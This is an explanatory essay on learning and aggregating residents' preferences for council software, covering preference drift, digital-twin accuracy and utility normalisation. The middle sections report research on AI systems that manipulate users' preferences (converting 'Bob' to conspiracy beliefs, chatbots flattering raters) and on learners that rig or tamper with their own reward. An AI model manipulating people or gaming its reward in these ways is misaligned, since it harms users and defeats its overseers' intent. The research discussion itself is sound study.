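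Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger group, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People seemed to resemble themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. The comparison understates the difference, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while each single-session model was fitted to only 60 answers.

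Models fitted to single sessions from simulated participants, who always followed one fixed rule, agreed on only 89% of pairs. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement found with real participants would probably have appeared even if nobody had wavered. The researchers take the other nine as evidence that people changed how they decided, but those points could also come from people with fixed priorities who answer close calls at random, which the simulated participants never did.

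Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers divided people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their session models:

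| Answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for those in the first. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since people who answer the same question differently are harder to predict. A better test of real change is whether a model's errors increase with time since training, because people answering at random at a constant rate would not cause an increase. For people in the last row, errors did increase over time for models trained on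 three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used. This suggests that some people's priorities changed, although growing boredom with kidney questions could produce the same pattern.

Even a real shift can be hard to interpret. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their last session reflects their preferences best, or they may have been tired, in which case the first session is the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Both studies lasted only about two weeks and used hypothetical patients, so they provide little evidence of how a resident's priorities change over several years.

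### How far back to look

Suppose Omar answers 20 questions a month for the council, and his rate of picking the shelter falls from 80% to 50% halfway through the year. At the end of December, a twelve-month average gives 65%, which was not his rate in any month. Using only December's answers avoids this bias, but with 20 answers the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points.

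The table gives the typical error of the estimate, in percentage points, for different window lengths. These errors include both bias and random error, and they apply if Omar's rate had been 80% for a long time before it fell.

| Window | One month after the fall | Six months after the fall | If his rate had stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 months | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 months | 25 | 5 | 4 |
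| 12 months | 28 | 15 | 3 |

The six-month window does best in December only because it happens to start when Omar changed. A month after the fall it was the second worst. The council can't choose the right window length without knowing when people will change, and Hidalgo's suggestion of an expiry date for preferences has the same problem.

The software could instead use a long window until recent answers stop fitting it. For example, it could start again whenever Omar picks the shelter 12 times or fewer in a month. This rule would catch his fall to 50% within a month 87% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm in 3% of the months in which he hadn't changed, so a town with 100 residents like him would get about three false alarms a month. It would often miss smaller changes at first, since a fall to 70% would trigger the alarm in only 23% of months. The council can tolerate false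 alarms if they lead only to a few extra questions, but not if each one makes the software discard years of answers.

Some apparent changes are better handled by improving the model than by discarding older answers. If Omar wants the shelter when it rains, he may choose it less often every summer and more often every winter. A model that used only the last month's answers would lag behind these shifts, whereas one that included the weather could predict them. Keswani and colleagues make a similar point about technical remedies in general. Giving recent answers more weight suits real changes, and training methods that tolerate noise suit random ones, but neither helps determine which kind of change a particular person is showing.

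### When the software can change what people want

The problem gets harder when the software influences people's preferences as well as learning from them. Suppose the town can build bus shelters quickly and cheaply, while cycle lanes take years. The council lets its software choose the stories in the residents' newsletter, and trains it to raise the satisfaction residents report each month. If stories about cold bus queues make people want shelters, running those stories will raise reported satisfaction, because the council can deliver shelters. The software then learns to run them, although nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone.

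Influence can also build up when a designer cares only about behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that preferences and behaviour shape each other. A resident who clicks on a story about buses is shown more such stories, may become more interested in buses, and then clicks more.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the software does. In its main example, the software decides each day whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. One day of them turns him into a believer, and one day without them turns him back. The ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. The believer gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day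 with them. Each version of Bob applies his own scores to every day, including days when he is the other version.

If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the totals over ten days are:

| Whose scores count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

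Counting his present preferences favours converting him, even though it looks respectful. Compared with leaving him alone, conversion loses 110 points on the first day and gains 90 on every later day, so it scores higher overall once the software plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and permanently. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, software that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

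Counting his final preferences is worse, because converting him is then worthwhile even over a single day. Carroll and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it. The chatbot can then score well by flattering the reader or hiding the answer's faults.

Counting Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he didn't start out as a believer. If the software first met him as a believer, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and convert him again if he ever lost interest. Serving initial preferences can also lead someone into a life he hates. In a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. Software that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.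 Software that counted his present preferences would leave him alone, which works well for him even though the same objective fails Bob.

Another example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, makes it doubtful that any formula could choose the right preferences. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let a news feed convert Bob, yet a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish them, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. Somebody therefore has to make a normative assumption about which version of a person's preferences should count.

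Limiting how far ahead the software plans only partly solves the problem. A two-day limit would protect Bob when his present preferences count. But software that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later makes readers trust the software's recommendations less. Planning further ahead can reveal this loss of trust, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored it. Carroll and colleagues built their examples to show that each objective can fail, so we can't use the examples to estimate how often real systems influence people in this way.

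### Learning only from what the software cannot change

Another remedy is to stop the software from affecting what it learns about people's preferences. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out what this requires in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. Banking earns the child 10 points and medicine earns 1.

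If both parents would give the same answer, the child can learn it by asking either one. The learning process is then "uninfluenceable", meaning that what the child learns depends only on facts about the world. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants points will ask the mother. This makes the process "riggable". A process is unriggable if the reward function the learner ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the learner does.

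A riggable process can make a learner give up points for no benefit. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her and ends up with 9 points instead of 1, even though the lost point leaves the child worse off both as a banker and as a doctor.

An unriggable learning process can still let a program manipulate its own reward, and only an uninfluenceable process rules this out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. With or without the swap, the reward has a 50% chance of favouring white, so the process counts as unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will make the swap.

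Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid. In one version, the program could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking them. Without an answer, its reward remained an even mix of the two careers, and it went straight for the banker's money, earning a nominal score of 4.9. By the doctor's standard, it scored −0.1, while a program with an uninfluenceable process scored 0.9. The council's equivalent would be software that stopped surveying a neighbourhood because it could predict an inconvenient answer.

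Their remedy works for any learning process. People could tell a program to maximise whatever reward they would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had turned the program on. The program could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what people would otherwise have written. The council could approximate this by learning from a group of residents who never receive the newsletter. But those residents would miss out on the newsletter, and they would still talk to neighbours who read it.

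The largest drawback is that people lose much of their ability to correct the software. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, even what counts as asking a parent. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change. A council would probably be wise to accept such a compromise, because its first model is likely to contain mistakes that residents can spot.

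The remedy also doesn't stop the software from changing people. Preferences that someone wrote down an hour before switching the software on are safe from its influence, but they are still initial preferences, and software that followed them would still steer the would-be poet into poetry. Carroll and colleagues consider using the preferences people would have developed without the software. This allows for ordinary growth, but it gives the software no reason to help anyone improve on that growth, and it still fails the poet. They also consider banning any action that would alter how preferences develop, but in most of their examples the software may then do nothing at all.

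Their own proposal permits some influence. The software may follow a plan only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the plans that qualify, it picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This protects every version of Bob from a loss, but it also lets each version veto a plan. For both Bob and Diana, the rule allows only doing nothing. A tutor or therapist could work under this rule only if the person would consider the change worthwhile both before and after it.

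### Asking people which changes they want

People may also have views about how their preferences should change. Franklin and colleagues call these "preference-change preferences" and distinguish them from meta-preferences. Ruth, who wishes she were a cyclist, might be glad to become one by riding quiet streets with a friend, but object if the council's software made her one by hiding reports of accidents. Giving more weight to her wish to cycle, as Armstrong's method does, wouldn't account for which way of becoming a cyclist she accepts.

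Franklin and colleagues suggest that influence should engage a person's capacity for reflection and serve that person's own goals. They cite an argument that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. They also cite the draft EU AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes harm. A ban on all influence would go too far, since schools, therapists and public health campaigns try to shape preferences, often with the person's agreement.

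It is hard to decide when to ask people whether they approve of a change. Bob would refuse to become a believer if asked beforehand, but would approve of having become one if asked afterwards, so asking only afterwards favours whoever persuaded him most successfully. But asking only beforehand could stop Diana's trainer from ever nudging her, and people can't always foresee what they will be glad of. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. The council should therefore not let the software that needs approval for a change write the question.

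Carroll and colleagues say that their model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions don't score the change from one reward function to another. A council could still approximate them by asking residents in advance which kinds of message they accept, recording what the software showed them, and asking again after their preferences had changed. If the two answers agreed, the software could adopt the new preferences. If they conflicted, as Bob's would, it could keep using the old ones until a member of staff had spoken to the resident. This would take staff time, and the software would sometimes ignore a sincere change of mind for weeks.

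## How accurately individuals can be predicted

Suppose the council's software predicts whether each of 40 residents would support a skate park, and the council then asks them. Twenty-eight support it and 12 oppose it. The software predicted correctly for 23 of the supporters and 7 of the opponents, so its raw accuracy (the share of answers it got right) is 30 out of 40, or 75%. That is only 5 percentage points better than predicting "yes" for everybody, which would have been right 70% of the time.

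Correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish between residents. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the answers, and 0 if they give no indication of who answered what. Here it is only 0.40. Correlation can also be high when few or no predictions are right. If residents rate the skate park from 1 to 10 and the software always predicts one point too high, every prediction is wrong, but the correlation is 1.

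Reported accuracy also depends on how predictions are scored. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Random guesses can score above 60% on a measure like this, so a score of 75% is much less impressive than matching 75% of answers exactly.

Normalised accuracy divides a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If the software gets 33% of answers right on a question with several options, and residents repeat their own answers 73% of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.33/0.73, or 0.45. This allows for questions that people answer inconsistently. Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because a person's answers match their usual answer more often than they match one another. On the contested pairs in the kidney study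 by Boerstler and colleagues, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have a normalised accuracy of 0.86/0.76, or 1.13.

### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. They collected the data in 2024 and have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, using a script by other researchers that covered their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. It also asked its own follow-up questions.

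Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-question personality test. They also played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers made several twins of each person, each built from different information, and withheld from each twin the person's answers to the survey questions it had to predict. For personality, they withheld every answer about the trait being predicted. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, which left 150.

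| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched exactly | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – | 0.39 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The person's short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
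| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The twins given both interview and survey answers had a normalised accuracy of 0.92 on the survey, compared with 0.77 for those given only demographics. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 0.75, so demographics alone barely improved the predictions.

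The personality figures overstate the twins' accuracy. They compare the five trait scores within each person, so a twin scores higher if it reproduces a pattern most people share, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. Park and colleagues also measured how well the interview twins predicted who scored higher than whom on each trait. By that measure the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.56, while people's own two sets of scores correlated at 0.86.

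When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, the twins' survey accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points gave 68.7%, so the twins' accuracy depended mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

Some of the twins' success came from finding answers in the transcript. In a check on 200 participants, people had stated the answers to about 10% of their survey questions in the interview, and had stated or implied the answers to 41%. For example, someone who mentions being on disability benefits for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Interviews covered about 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Even where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, the interview twins were about five points more accurate than the demographic ones.

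With GPT-4o, the interview twins matched 65.6% of answers and the demographic twins 56.2%. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised both figures by about four points, so the interview twins still led by about nine. The newer model was evidently better at predicting how people answer surveys in general, but not noticeably better at using the interviews.

A council that can survey some of its residents may not need a language model. Park and colleagues trained an older kind of statistical model, built from many small decision trees, to predict a person's answer to each target question from their demographics and other survey answers. Trained on 200 other participants' answers per question, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins, and with about 840 it reached 72.6%. The best result, 75.2%, came from a smaller language model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys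 and answers to the target questions. The same model trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2%.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people. They did the initial analyses before founding it and the revisions afterwards.

### High accuracy with low correlation

Toubia and colleagues designed the Twin-2K-500 dataset for building digital twins. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions over four rounds: 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, and the rest on demographics, economic preferences, decision-making and prices. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original twins were 71.7% accurate on average, about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

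Peng and colleagues then ran what has become known as the mega-study, which tested twins from this dataset on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the results:

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the answers in the dataset | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 62.9% |

A twin given 500 of a person's answers was 11.9 points more accurate than random guessing, but only 1.4 points more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The other 10.5 points came from general patterns in how people answer. The correlation across people between the twins' predictions and the actual answers averaged 0.197, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

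These results are compatible with the high accuracy of the original twins, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose half of a group of residents answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a quarter answer 4 and a quarter answer 6. Predicting 5 for everyone would be 92% accurate with partial credit, but would capture none of the differences between them. Normalising the accuracy doesn't solve this problem. The original figures imply that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers. If people in the mega-study were equally consistent, the model given no information about them would have had a normalised accuracy of about 0.90.

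It is harder to explain why personal data added 12 points for Park and colleagues and almost nothing in the mega-study. The language model was probably not the main reason, since Park and colleagues' earlier twins, which used GPT-4o, gained just as much. Part of the difference may come from partial credit, which reduces the penalty for a wrong guess. The more important reason is probably how closely the new questions resembled the old ones. Someone's views on abortion and religion predict their views on school prayer well, but a personality test may not predict much about how they react to an unfamiliar experiment. The economic games support this explanation, because the same twins gained a lot on the survey and nothing on the games.

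### Twins from data that already exist

Most organisations can't interview everyone for two hours, but many already hold years of records. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore built twins of 500 people using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years and was not designed for this purpose. They tested the twins on 183 questions whose answers they had held back.

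They built twins in 60 ways, giving three openly available language models different amounts of information and different instructions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. That correlation is three times the mega-study's, though here too the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information. The panel covers employment, family and household equipment, and answers on these subjects often help predict one another.

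The twins were more accurate when given a person's actual questions and answers than when given a written summary of the person. Asking the model to reason before answering left accuracy unchanged but raised the correlation, which means the twins became better at distinguishing one person from another. More information also helped, but the gains diminished beyond the most informative three-quarters of the questions.

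Personal writing has been much less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as those people would. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, so a current one might do better.

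When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores, it turned them into fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so the models were not simply unable to play a character. The posts may not have contained the information they needed. An interviewer can ask about health or religion, while someone's posts may be mostly holiday photographs and birthday wishes. In Park and colleagues' study, the paragraph that people wrote about themselves was also no more useful than their demographics.

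### Replacing part of a survey

If twins were accurate enough, the council could ask fewer residents. To estimate the town's average rating of the skate park, it could take the twins' average rating for the whole town, ask 100 residents for their own ratings, and correct the twins' average by the average gap between those residents' answers and their twins' predictions. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The correction removes any error that all the twins share, such as rating skate parks too highly.

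How much asking this saves depends on the correlation *r* between twins and people. If the council has twins for many more residents than it asks, and gives their predictions the best possible weight, 100 real answers are as informative as

100 / (1 − *r*²)

answers without twins. A correlation of 0.2, as in the mega-study, makes 100 answers worth about 104. A correlation of 0.6, close to the best German result, makes them worth about 156. In practice the council would gain less, because it would have to estimate the best weight from the same 100 answers.

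Wang and colleagues tested this by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which people differed from the average. If the council shuffled the twins' answers among the residents, the average would stay the same, so a correct average doesn't show that any twin resembles the resident it models.

One explanation was that these studies had little to do with the information given to the twins. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how supporters of one American party think the other party sees them, since knowing someone's party should help predict their answers. Newer models and more information about each person improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people the researchers would need to ask. When there were few human answers, the correction often gave no stable gain.

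### Training on behaviour in experiments

Binz and colleagues took a different approach from digital twins with Centaur. They further trained a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on step-by-step records of people's behaviour in psychological experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the training data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur was better than earlier models at predicting the behaviour of people whose data it hadn't seen, including on new tasks.

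Centaur therefore gives some hope of predicting the kinds of behaviour that interviews don't. But a model can get better at predicting choices by learning what people usually do, without learning much about any one person. In the economic games, the language model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers reduced the average error to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary twins, by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

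In a 2026 follow-up, Binz and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes its behaviour less like that of humans. In their experiments, telling the assistant to adopt a persona didn't improve its predictions of individuals. This is a problem for digital twins, which are usually assistants given a description of a person.

### Where prediction is weakest

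The trust game shows how predictions of economic behaviour can go wrong. A player receives $3 and can send some of it to a stranger. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. On average, people sent 68% of their money, while their twins with both interview and survey answers sent 52%. The language model sent 50% when given no information about the person, so the twins' average was close to the model's default.

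Park and colleagues describe the twins' play across the five games as too rational, meaning too close to the choice that earns the most. That description doesn't fit this game well, because the twins' excessive caution would have cost them money. Strangers returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so a player earned $1.41 for each dollar sent and would have done best by sending everything.

In the games, two correlations rank the twins in opposite orders. Across the five choices within each person, the demographic twins score 0.56 and the combined twins 0.45, but this measure mostly reflects knowledge of which games lead people to hand over larger sums. On predicting who gave more than whom in each game, the demographic twins score 0.04 and the combined twins 0.11, both too low to be much use. People's own retest correlation on this second measure was 0.44. The interviews could add little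 here because they gave any basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases.

Unusual people are also hard to predict. Di Cursi and colleagues found that models predicted people near the middle of a personality trait better than people at the ends. For people at the ends, the models' predictions often stayed near the centre, or were good at one end and bad at the other. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the demographic twins' answers had 70% of the spread of people's answers, and the combined twins' answers had 87%. A twin of someone who cares unusually strongly about a skate park would probably show that they like it, but underestimate how much.

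Richer data did help the twins avoid stereotypes. When a combined twin's answer differed from the one the person's demographics suggested, the twin was right 64% of the time. The gap in accuracy between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 points. The twins were still least accurate for people without a high-school diploma and people in the poorest households, but these people's own answers also changed most over the two weeks.

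New questions are a bigger problem for the council, because it usually needs predictions about projects residents haven't considered before. The mega-study suggests that hundreds of answers on other subjects may hardly help. The council could train a model on some residents' answers about the skate park, as the decision-tree method requires, but it would then have to ask some residents about each new proposal.

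### How much of the error is people's own inconsistency

Even a perfect model would make mistakes if people sometimes answered at random. We can estimate how much this matters by dividing the correlation between twin and person by √(*a* × *b*), which corrects it for noise. Here *a* is the correlation between the person's two sets of answers, and *b* is the correlation between two runs of the twin. The result would be 1 if people's inconsistency were the only problem. For survey questions with ordered answers, it is 0.64/√(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74.

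The square of the corrected correlation is roughly the share of the stable differences between people that the twins capture. The first two rows below use the combined twins and the others use the interview twins:

| Type of answer | People's retest correlation | Twins' correlation | Corrected for noise | Share of stable differences captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, ordered answers | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 55% |
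| Survey, yes or no | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 67% |
| Personality scores | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Economic games | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 4% |

People are much less consistent in the games than in the survey, but this explains only a small part of the twins' failure in the games. The twins do much better on yes-or-no survey questions, though they still miss about a third of the stable differences.

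The yes-or-no questions also allow an estimate of the highest possible accuracy. Participants gave the same answer 88.4% of the time when asked again. If everyone wavered equally on every question, a model that knew each person's usual answers would be right 94% of the time. If instead some answers never changed and people answered the rest at random, the limit would be 88%. The combined twins reached 83.8% and the specially trained model 86.1%, so both could still improve.

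These calculations treat every changed answer as noise, but some people may really have changed their minds, as some participants in the studies of moral judgement seem to have done. Others may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were. When Park and colleagues scored the combined twins against the answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twins' accuracy hardly changed. The survey answers probably partly reflected how people felt that day. The lower figure is more relevant to a council, which would use its predictions weeks or months after collecting the data.

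Part of the remaining error comes from the language model. Given the same people's interviews and survey answers, GPT-4o matched 68.3% of answers, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% and the specially trained model matched 75.2%. Missing information probably explains much of the rest, but more conversation of the same kind would probably add little, since using a fifth of the interview lowered accuracy by only about two points. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use. For the skate park, the council would probably learn more from a few questions about similar projects than from another hour of interviewing each resident about their life.

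## Weighing different people's preferences on one scale

Once the council has a prediction for each resident, it has to choose between people who want different things. Suppose Ana and Ben have scored the three projects out of 10, and Chloe has scored them out of 100:

| | Shelter | Lane | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Raw total | 20 | 74.5 | 100 |
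| Total with each person rescaled to 0–1 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

The playground has the highest raw total because Chloe used a longer scale. If the council rescales the scores so that each person's worst project gets 0 and their best gets 1, the lane wins narrowly. If it counts first choices, the shelter wins.

### Why add utilities at all

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, such as a lane that has a 70% chance of opening next year. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

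- Each person's preferences between lotteries are consistent enough that the person acts as if maximising expected utility.
- The group's preferences, which the council will act on, are consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

It follows that the group's utility for any option *x* must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to decisions:

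*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with every weight positive.

In outline, the proof is as follows. If each resident's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If the council tosses a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, each resident's expected utility is halfway between the values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. With a biased coin, each is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant behaves this way. The third assumption makes the weights positive.

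The theorem rules out some attractive ideas about fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben want the town's last allotment equally badly. With equal weights, giving it to Ana outright gives the same total utility as tossing a coin, yet many people would prefer the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. A defender of the theorem can reply that losing a fair toss is a better outcome for Ben than being passed over, and that his utility function should reflect this. The council would then have to measure how much residents mind unfair treatment.

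Disagreement about facts causes another problem. Suppose the council proposes a six-month trial of closing the high street to cars. Ana supports it because she expects it to fail and end the idea for good, while Chloe supports it because she expects it to succeed and become permanent. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the outcome. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that when people disagree about probabilities, group preferences can't both be coherent and always follow unanimous wishes. The council would have to apply one set of forecasts to everyone's preferences, even if the residents don't believe those forecasts.

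Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If Ana's and Ben's rescaled scores each get a weight of 1, the shelter wins when Chloe's weight is below about 0.92, the lane wins when it is between 0.92 and 3.63, and the playground wins above that. All of these weights satisfy the theorem, so it gives the council a reason to add utilities but doesn't rule out any of the three projects.

### Comparing one person with another

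The weights are hard to choose because utilities inferred from choices have no natural unit. The forum post *zero utils why utility wants to be additive* argues that if a utility function only describes how someone acts, shifting or stretching it should make no difference.

Yet people make rough comparisons all the time. Almost everyone would agree that a resident who can't leave home without a ramp has more at stake than one who dislikes the colour of a bench. Harsanyi suggested basing such comparisons on how an observer would rank people's lives after imagining living each one. Adler (2014) explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that the comparisons would come from a ranking that all such observers supposedly share. If Ruth and Omar imagine the same two lives and rank them differently, the council has to resolve that disagreement too.

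Another approach rescales everyone's utilities by a fixed formula. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, as in the table. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so everyone's scores are equally spread out. If we set each person's worst project to 0 and then divide, the totals are 4.70 for the shelter, 4.85 for the lane and 2.43 for the playground, so the lane wins again.

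The two methods can select different projects when there are more options. Suppose there are ten projects. On the 0–1 scale, Dan gives five of them 1 and the other five 0. Eva gives one project 1, one 0 and the other eight 0.5. The council has to choose between project A, which Dan scores 1 and Eva scores 0.5, and project B, which Dan scores 0 and Eva scores 1. Dan prefers A by 1 and Eva prefers B by 0.5, so range normalisation selects A. Variance normalisation divides each person's gap by the standard deviation of their scores, which is 0.5 for Dan and about 0.22 for Eva. The gaps become 2.0 for Dan and about 2.2 for Eva, so this method selects B.

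Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance normalisation because they think it comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. Range normalisation gives too much influence to people like Dan, who sort everything into good and bad. Most of their examples concern a person unsure which moral theory is right, which poses the same mathematical problem. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation treats one lie under the second theory as equal in badness to those ten billion lives under the first, so that person should refuse to lie even to a murderer at the door. The paper formalises "equal say" in two ways, and only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

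Other rules that look fair can treat opposite tastes unequally. The economist Amartya Sen mentioned giving each person's worst option 0 and making their scores add up to 1. With three projects, someone who loves one and is indifferent between the others can score the favourite a full point above the rest. Someone who hates one and is indifferent between the others can score it only half a point below them. The first person has twice the influence of the second, even though their preferences are mirror images. Both range and variance normalisation avoid this.

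Range normalisation is easy to explain to residents, and it isn't affected by how many similar options are on the list. Suppose the council lists twenty equally good shelter designs as separate projects, alongside the lane and the playground. Variance normalisation then switches from the lane to a shelter, because the extra designs change everyone's standard deviation. Range normalisation still picks the lane. A modeller could avoid the switch by weighting the twenty designs as one option, but would have to decide which designs count as the same.

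People can gain by answering dishonestly under either method. Under range normalisation, Ana can get the shelter by scoring the lane 5 instead of 6, which lowers the lane's total to 1.95. Variance normalisation gives her some reason not to exaggerate, because scoring the lane 0 would raise her standard deviation and shrink the gap she could express between the shelter and the playground from 2.43 to 2.12. But that deters her only if the playground has a chance of winning. If she knows that only the shelter or the lane can win, she can get the shelter by scoring the lane 5 under variance normalisation too. Years of bus-card records would be harder to fake than questionnaire answers, though residents might take extra bus trips to influence the result if they knew the council was using the records.

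The council also has to decide which options to normalise over. Suppose the playground turns out to be illegal and the council rescales the remaining two projects. Each person now gives one project 0 and the other 1, so the shelter beats the lane by 2 to 1. Removing the playground, which was going to lose, has changed the winner. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method that rescales separately for each decision can prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*.

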